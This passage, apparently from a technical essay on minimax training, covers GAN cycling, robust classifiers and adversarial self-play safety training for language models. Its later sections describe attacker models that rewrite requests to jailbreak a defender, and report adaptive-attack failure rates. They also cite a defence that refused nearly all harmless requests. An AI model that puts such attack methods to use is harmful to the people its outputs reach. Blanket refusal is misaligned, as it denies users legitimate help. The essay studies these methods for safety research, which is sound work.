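Increasing the penalty speeds up convergence until γ = 1. Above that, the rotation disappears, but the penalty holds the discriminator so close to zero that the generator barely moves.

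Restarting the discriminator also removes the rotation. Before every generator step, Fiez and colleagues drew a new random y between −0.1 and 0.1 and gave it ten ascent steps of size 0.01. The generator's parameter x moved steadily to 0, whereas simultaneous and alternating play both cycled. The ten steps add only about 0.05x to the random start, so on average the generator descends the function 0.025x², approximately, whose slope is 0.05x. If the generator treats y as fixed, its average gradient is only half that slope. This fits their finding that training converged more slowly when the generator did not differentiate through the discriminator's steps.

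They repeated the experiment with data from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, giving a newly initialised discriminator network 15 steps each time. All ten runs recovered all eight clusters. A discriminator for photographs would probably learn very little in 15 steps from scratch, so it is unclear how far the method scales.

### Learning where the divergence is flat

GAN training departed from the zero-sum game from the start. Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated sample being real. In the zero-sum game, the generator minimizes log(1 − D), but the original GAN code used the "non-saturating" loss −log D for its published results. In the Dirac-GAN at x = 1 and y = 10, this change raises the generator's gradient from 0.0005 to almost 10.

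The two losses then no longer sum to a constant, so there is no single payoff, and the game value and duality gap lose their meaning. The rotation changes as well. In the Dirac-GAN with the non-saturating loss,

½ · d/dt (x² + y²) = −xy·tanh(xy/2),

which is never positive, so continuous play drifts inwards. The drift fades with the fourth power of the distance, however, and finite simultaneous steps push outwards. A rough averaging calculation suggests that the two balance on a cycle of radius √(2η), or 0.14 at η = 0.01.

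*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) tested whether GAN training has to reduce a divergence at every step. If the discriminator is optimal, the zero-sum generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the real and generated distributions and equals Φ up to constants. This divergence stays at its maximum as long as the two distributions do not overlap, as in the Dirac-GAN.

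Fedus and colleagues placed the data on a line in a higher-dimensional space and gave the generator a second line to move. When the two lines start out parallel, the divergence provides no useful gradient. They trained each GAN variant for 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates per generator update. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure its distance from the fitted one directly. The non-saturating GAN moved its line onto the data, though in higher dimensions it fit the data less well than the variants with gradient penalties.

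The result rules out the argument that GANs must fail wherever the divergence gives no gradient. It does not isolate why they succeeded. The discriminator was imperfect, but the generator also used a different loss, the non-saturating one, and Fedus and colleagues point out that its gradient does not vanish even when the discriminator is optimal. The non-saturating GAN also did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10, so bringing the inner player closer to its best reply did not help.

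The penalties in these experiments pull the norm of the discriminator's slope towards 1 rather than 0. In the Dirac-GAN, that would push y towards 1 or −1 even at x = 0, which would move the generator away from the correct solution as soon as it got there. Yet on the line data, the same penalties stabilised training and improved convergence. So although the Dirac-GAN helps explain why rotation occurs, it is a poor basis for choosing between regularisers.

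### Robust classifiers and the number of inner steps

In robust classification, the adversary's variable is a small change to an input, and the trainer can compute it from scratch for each batch. When the trainer does this, the change depends only on the current classifier, so it does not lag behind the classifier's updates. The remaining error comes from stopping the inner ascent early.

More inner steps shrink that error. If the inner problem is strongly concave with κ = 10, each ascent step of size 1/ℓ cuts the squared distance to the best reply by at least a tenth. Twenty steps leave at most 35% of the original distance, and fifty leave at most about 7%. The minimiser's gradient error is at most ℓ times this distance, so the update approaches gradient descent on Φ as the number of inner steps grows. Without concavity, more steps may only bring the adversary closer to a poor local maximum.

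Lin and colleagues compared simultaneous play with a nested scheme. To make the inner problem concave, they subtracted a multiple of each perturbation's squared size from the classifier's loss. A large enough multiple makes the problem strongly concave. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a weak and a strong penalty. The nested scheme took 20 ascent steps of 0.001 for every descent step of 0.001, while simultaneous play used ascent steps of 0.001 and descent steps of 0.00005. Both methods therefore had the same total ascent per unit of descent, but simultaneous play split the classifier's move into 20 smaller ones.

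Its advantage in test accuracy for the same training time appeared on all three datasets and was largest on CIFAR-10. This is evidence about speed, but Lin and colleagues did not plot Φ, so we can't tell from the experiment which scheme came closer to descending it. Test accuracy can rise even if Φ has many small rises during training.

Fiez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST against an adversary that took ten gradient ascent steps. The adversary used no projection because their theorems do not cover projected ascent. They compared the standard update, which treats the finished perturbation as fixed, with one that also differentiates through the ten steps. They tested both versions against adversaries with other step counts, learning rates and optimisers. Over five runs, both were much more robust than a normally trained network, and differentiating through the steps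 did better than the standard update. Their theory guarantees progress only against the modelled adversary, so the tests against other adversaries are the more useful evidence.

### When the loss is not the error

Users of a robust classifier care about how often it makes mistakes, but the error rate has no useful gradient. Both players therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. This loss works well for the classifier because it bounds the error rate. A misclassified input has p of at most 1/2 and therefore a loss of at least log 2, so the share of inputs that can be misclassified under some allowed perturbation is at most Φ/log 2. For example, if the average worst-case loss Φ is below 0.069, no more than 10% of the inputs can be vulnerable.

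An adversary that maximises cross-entropy as a substitute for classification error can choose a perturbation that causes no mistake, even when another would. For example, an input might have three possible classes and two available perturbations. The first perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The second gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The adversary chooses the first because its loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.80, but the classifier still answers correctly, whereas the second would have caused a mistake.

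An error rate measured with a loss-maximising adversary can therefore be too low even if the adversary solves its problem perfectly. An adversary that maximises the margin, meaning the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, would find the mistake. But if the classifier keeps training on cross-entropy, the game is no longer zero-sum, and results that depend on a shared payoff no longer apply. Also, descent on Φ bounds the error only if the adversary comes close to the true maximum of the loss.

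### Do simultaneous updates generalise better?

Everything so far concerns the payoff on the training data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, study how far the outer value on new data exceeds its value on the n training examples. They bound this gap using algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example changes the resulting model's loss by at most ε, whatever the opponent plays, the expected gap is at most ε.

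For payoffs that are strongly concave in y, they compare stochastic simultaneous play with an algorithm that solves the inner problem fully at every step. Step sizes shrink like c/t, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, both bounds have the form Tᵖ/n, with p = a/(a + 1) and

a = cℓ(√ρ + 1) for simultaneous play, and a = cℓ(κ/2 + 1) for full maximisation,

where ρ is the timescale ratio. With κ = 10, c = 1/ℓ and equal step sizes, p is 2/3 for simultaneous play and 6/7 for full maximisation. The reason is that a full best reply can move κ times as far as x does, so a small change in the data can have a larger effect.

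Simultaneous play has the better bound when ρ is below κ²/4, which is 25 at κ = 10. The convergence proof of Lin and colleagues uses a much larger ratio, 1,936. The local guarantee of Li and colleagues needs a ratio of only 2κ = 20, so simultaneous play can have both the better bound and guaranteed convergence near a good solution, but nobody has proved this from an arbitrary start.

The bounds are also only upper limits, so a smaller bound does not prove a smaller gap. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face images, for 100,000 iterations. With one step per player, the estimated payoffs on training and test images stayed close. With 100 discriminator steps per generator step, a considerable gap opened after about 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000. This discriminator also had five times the learning rate, and its many extra updates gave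 it much more opportunity to memorise the training images. The experiment supports limiting the inner player's training, but it doesn't separate the effect of simultaneity from that of the amount of training. It is also weak evidence about robust classifiers, where the inner player is a perturbation, which can't memorise training images.

Simultaneous play can also generalise badly. For the payoff x·(z − y), where z is a data point, the generalisation gap is the inner product of x with the difference between the true mean and the sample mean. Simultaneous play spirals outwards in this game, so x grows and multiplies the sampling error. In a test with 1,000 samples in 50 dimensions, the gap grew exponentially for about 15,000 steps until the players reached their constraints, then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. With the implicit step described earlier, the gap stayed below 0.5.

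### Language models: what the equilibrium theorems prove

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers the rewritten version, and a separate judge model scores the answer. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, so a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0.

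The paper's theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer. An attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's payoff to −1, so at equilibrium that payoff must already be −1. But then the defender would gain by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

This argument assumes that each prompt has a fixed answer, but language models sample their answers, so it bounds only the expected reward. If the equilibrium payoff is 0, a prompt that the attacker never sends could get an unsafe answer half the time and an answer worth 1 the other half.

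*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's behaviour to be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer, such as a refusal, an optimal defender gives unsafe answers zero probability. The proof is short because the definition already assumes a defender that is optimal everywhere. In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the judge.

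*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* avoids a zero-sum game because an attacker that earned the negative of the defender's reward could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In its method, AdvGame, the attacker instead wins when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign request as harmful. The game has a unique equilibrium if players are penalized for deviating from a reference model and each player can set the probability of every possible text separately. The proof does not cover players that adjust network weights, as they do in practice.

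None of these results shows that training reaches an equilibrium. The Self-RedTeam paper says its theorem is not a convergence guarantee. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and approximate it by freezing one player while the other trains for a number of steps.

Cycling is less likely in these games than in xy because the defender sees the prompt before answering. If it could choose its answer to each prompt independently, the best answer would not depend on how often the attacker sent that prompt, so the defender's target would not change as the attacker trained. The defender's training still interacts with the attacker's for two reasons. The defender uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on new attacks also changes its answers to old ones. It also sees only the rewritten prompt, not the original request, so if harmful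 and benign requests can end up looking alike, the best answer depends on how often the attacker sends each kind.

### Language models: what the training curves show

In the Self-RedTeam runs, the self-play defender started out worse than one trained on a fixed set of attacks, then improved steadily as the attacker's success rate fell. Because its attacks never changed, the other defender quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, but it gave harmful answers 51% of the time on a separate set of adversarial prompts. The self-play defender did so 27% of the time, and the original 14-billion-parameter model 74%.

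AdvGame's ablations also support letting the attacker keep learning. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, its 7-billion-parameter defender gave harmful answers 8.5% of the time. When the attacker learned only the output format, the rate was 16.6%. AdvGame generates its training text using moving averages of both models' weights, and without this smoothing the rate rose to 49.5%. The smoothing resembles the averaging in convex-concave games, but the theorem for those games does not apply to averaged network weights, so the evidence for it here is only empirical.

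MAGIC's ablation gives weaker support for letting the attacker learn. On safety alone, training against a frozen attacker did better, with a failure rate of 12.7% on WildJailbreak compared with 19.8% for the full method. But the resulting model complied with only 81% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

Wen and colleagues also saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them against one another on 320 requests. Attackers improved early on, defenders adapted, and the results then levelled off. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium. Levelling off is necessary for convergence, but it would also happen if the attacker had got stuck. The test cannot distinguish convergence from a stuck attacker because all the attackers came from the same run.

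### What to log

We cannot answer such questions from the training loss, because it can improve when the player gets better or when its opponent gets worse. For the log to be useful, the opposition must be held constant, which can be done in two ways.

The more informative check is to freeze the player at regular intervals and train a new opponent against it. The result is a lower bound on the outer value, or on the failure rate if the opponent aims at failures. To make the results comparable over time, every new opponent needs the same budget of steps and restarts. At least some should start from fresh parameters, since a copy of the current opponent may be stuck in the same place. Raising the budget once or twice shows how loose the bound is. If training the opponent for ten times as many steps doubles the failure rate, the earlier rate was low because the opponent was weak.

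The language-model papers show how much the choice of opponent matters. In each row of the table, the last column gives the highest failure rate the paper reports among attack methods that adapt to the trained defender.

| Defender | Easier test | Failures on it | Failures against the strongest adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion parameters | Stored adversarial prompts | 8% | 66% |
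| MAGIC, 7 billion parameters | Unmodified harmful requests | 13% | 85% |
| AdvGame, 7 billion parameters | Stored adversarial prompts | 5% | 25% |

The attackers and requests differ between the rows, so the table does not rank the methods. For MAGIC's 85%, for instance, a request counts as a failure if any of ten rewriting strategies succeeds. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded against its defender 11% of the time. Two outside methods succeeded less often (7% and 10%), but the strongest succeeded more than twice as often, so the training attacker's success rate was not a reliable estimate of the worst case.

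Training new opponents takes a lot of compute, so between those checks a trainer can test against a fixed pool of past ones, which takes less. Because the pool is fixed, scores are comparable throughout the run, and they expose cycling. In the game xy on the square, starting from (1, 0), the minimiser saved after half a turn beats the maximiser saved after a quarter turn, with a payoff of about −1. Half a turn later, the minimiser loses to the same maximiser, with a payoff of about 1. A defender that starts failing against attackers it used to handle shows the same pattern. The pool can't reveal weaknesses that no past opponent found, and it stops being a fair test once the player trains on it. Some of its members should therefore come from other runs and stay out of training.

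The scoring also has to stay constant across runs. One AdvGame ablation replaced a judge that compared answers in pairs with one that scored them one at a time. The validation rewards went up, but the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. The rewards were not comparable because each run computed them with its own judge. A single judge that neither run trains on should score both.

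For a language model, the log should also include the rate at which the defender helps with harmless requests, because a defender that refuses everything counts as safe under the equilibrium theorems. One of the alternative defences tested in the Self-RedTeam paper nearly eliminated harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, but it also cut compliance with harmless requests from 92% to 0.4%. For a GAN, the log should include the variety of the generated samples, because a generator can fool a weak discriminator with a few good images.

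Finally, the checkpoint to keep is the one that does best against new opponents, and it may not be the last one. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that got lucky, so the chosen checkpoint needs another test against an opponent not used to select it.
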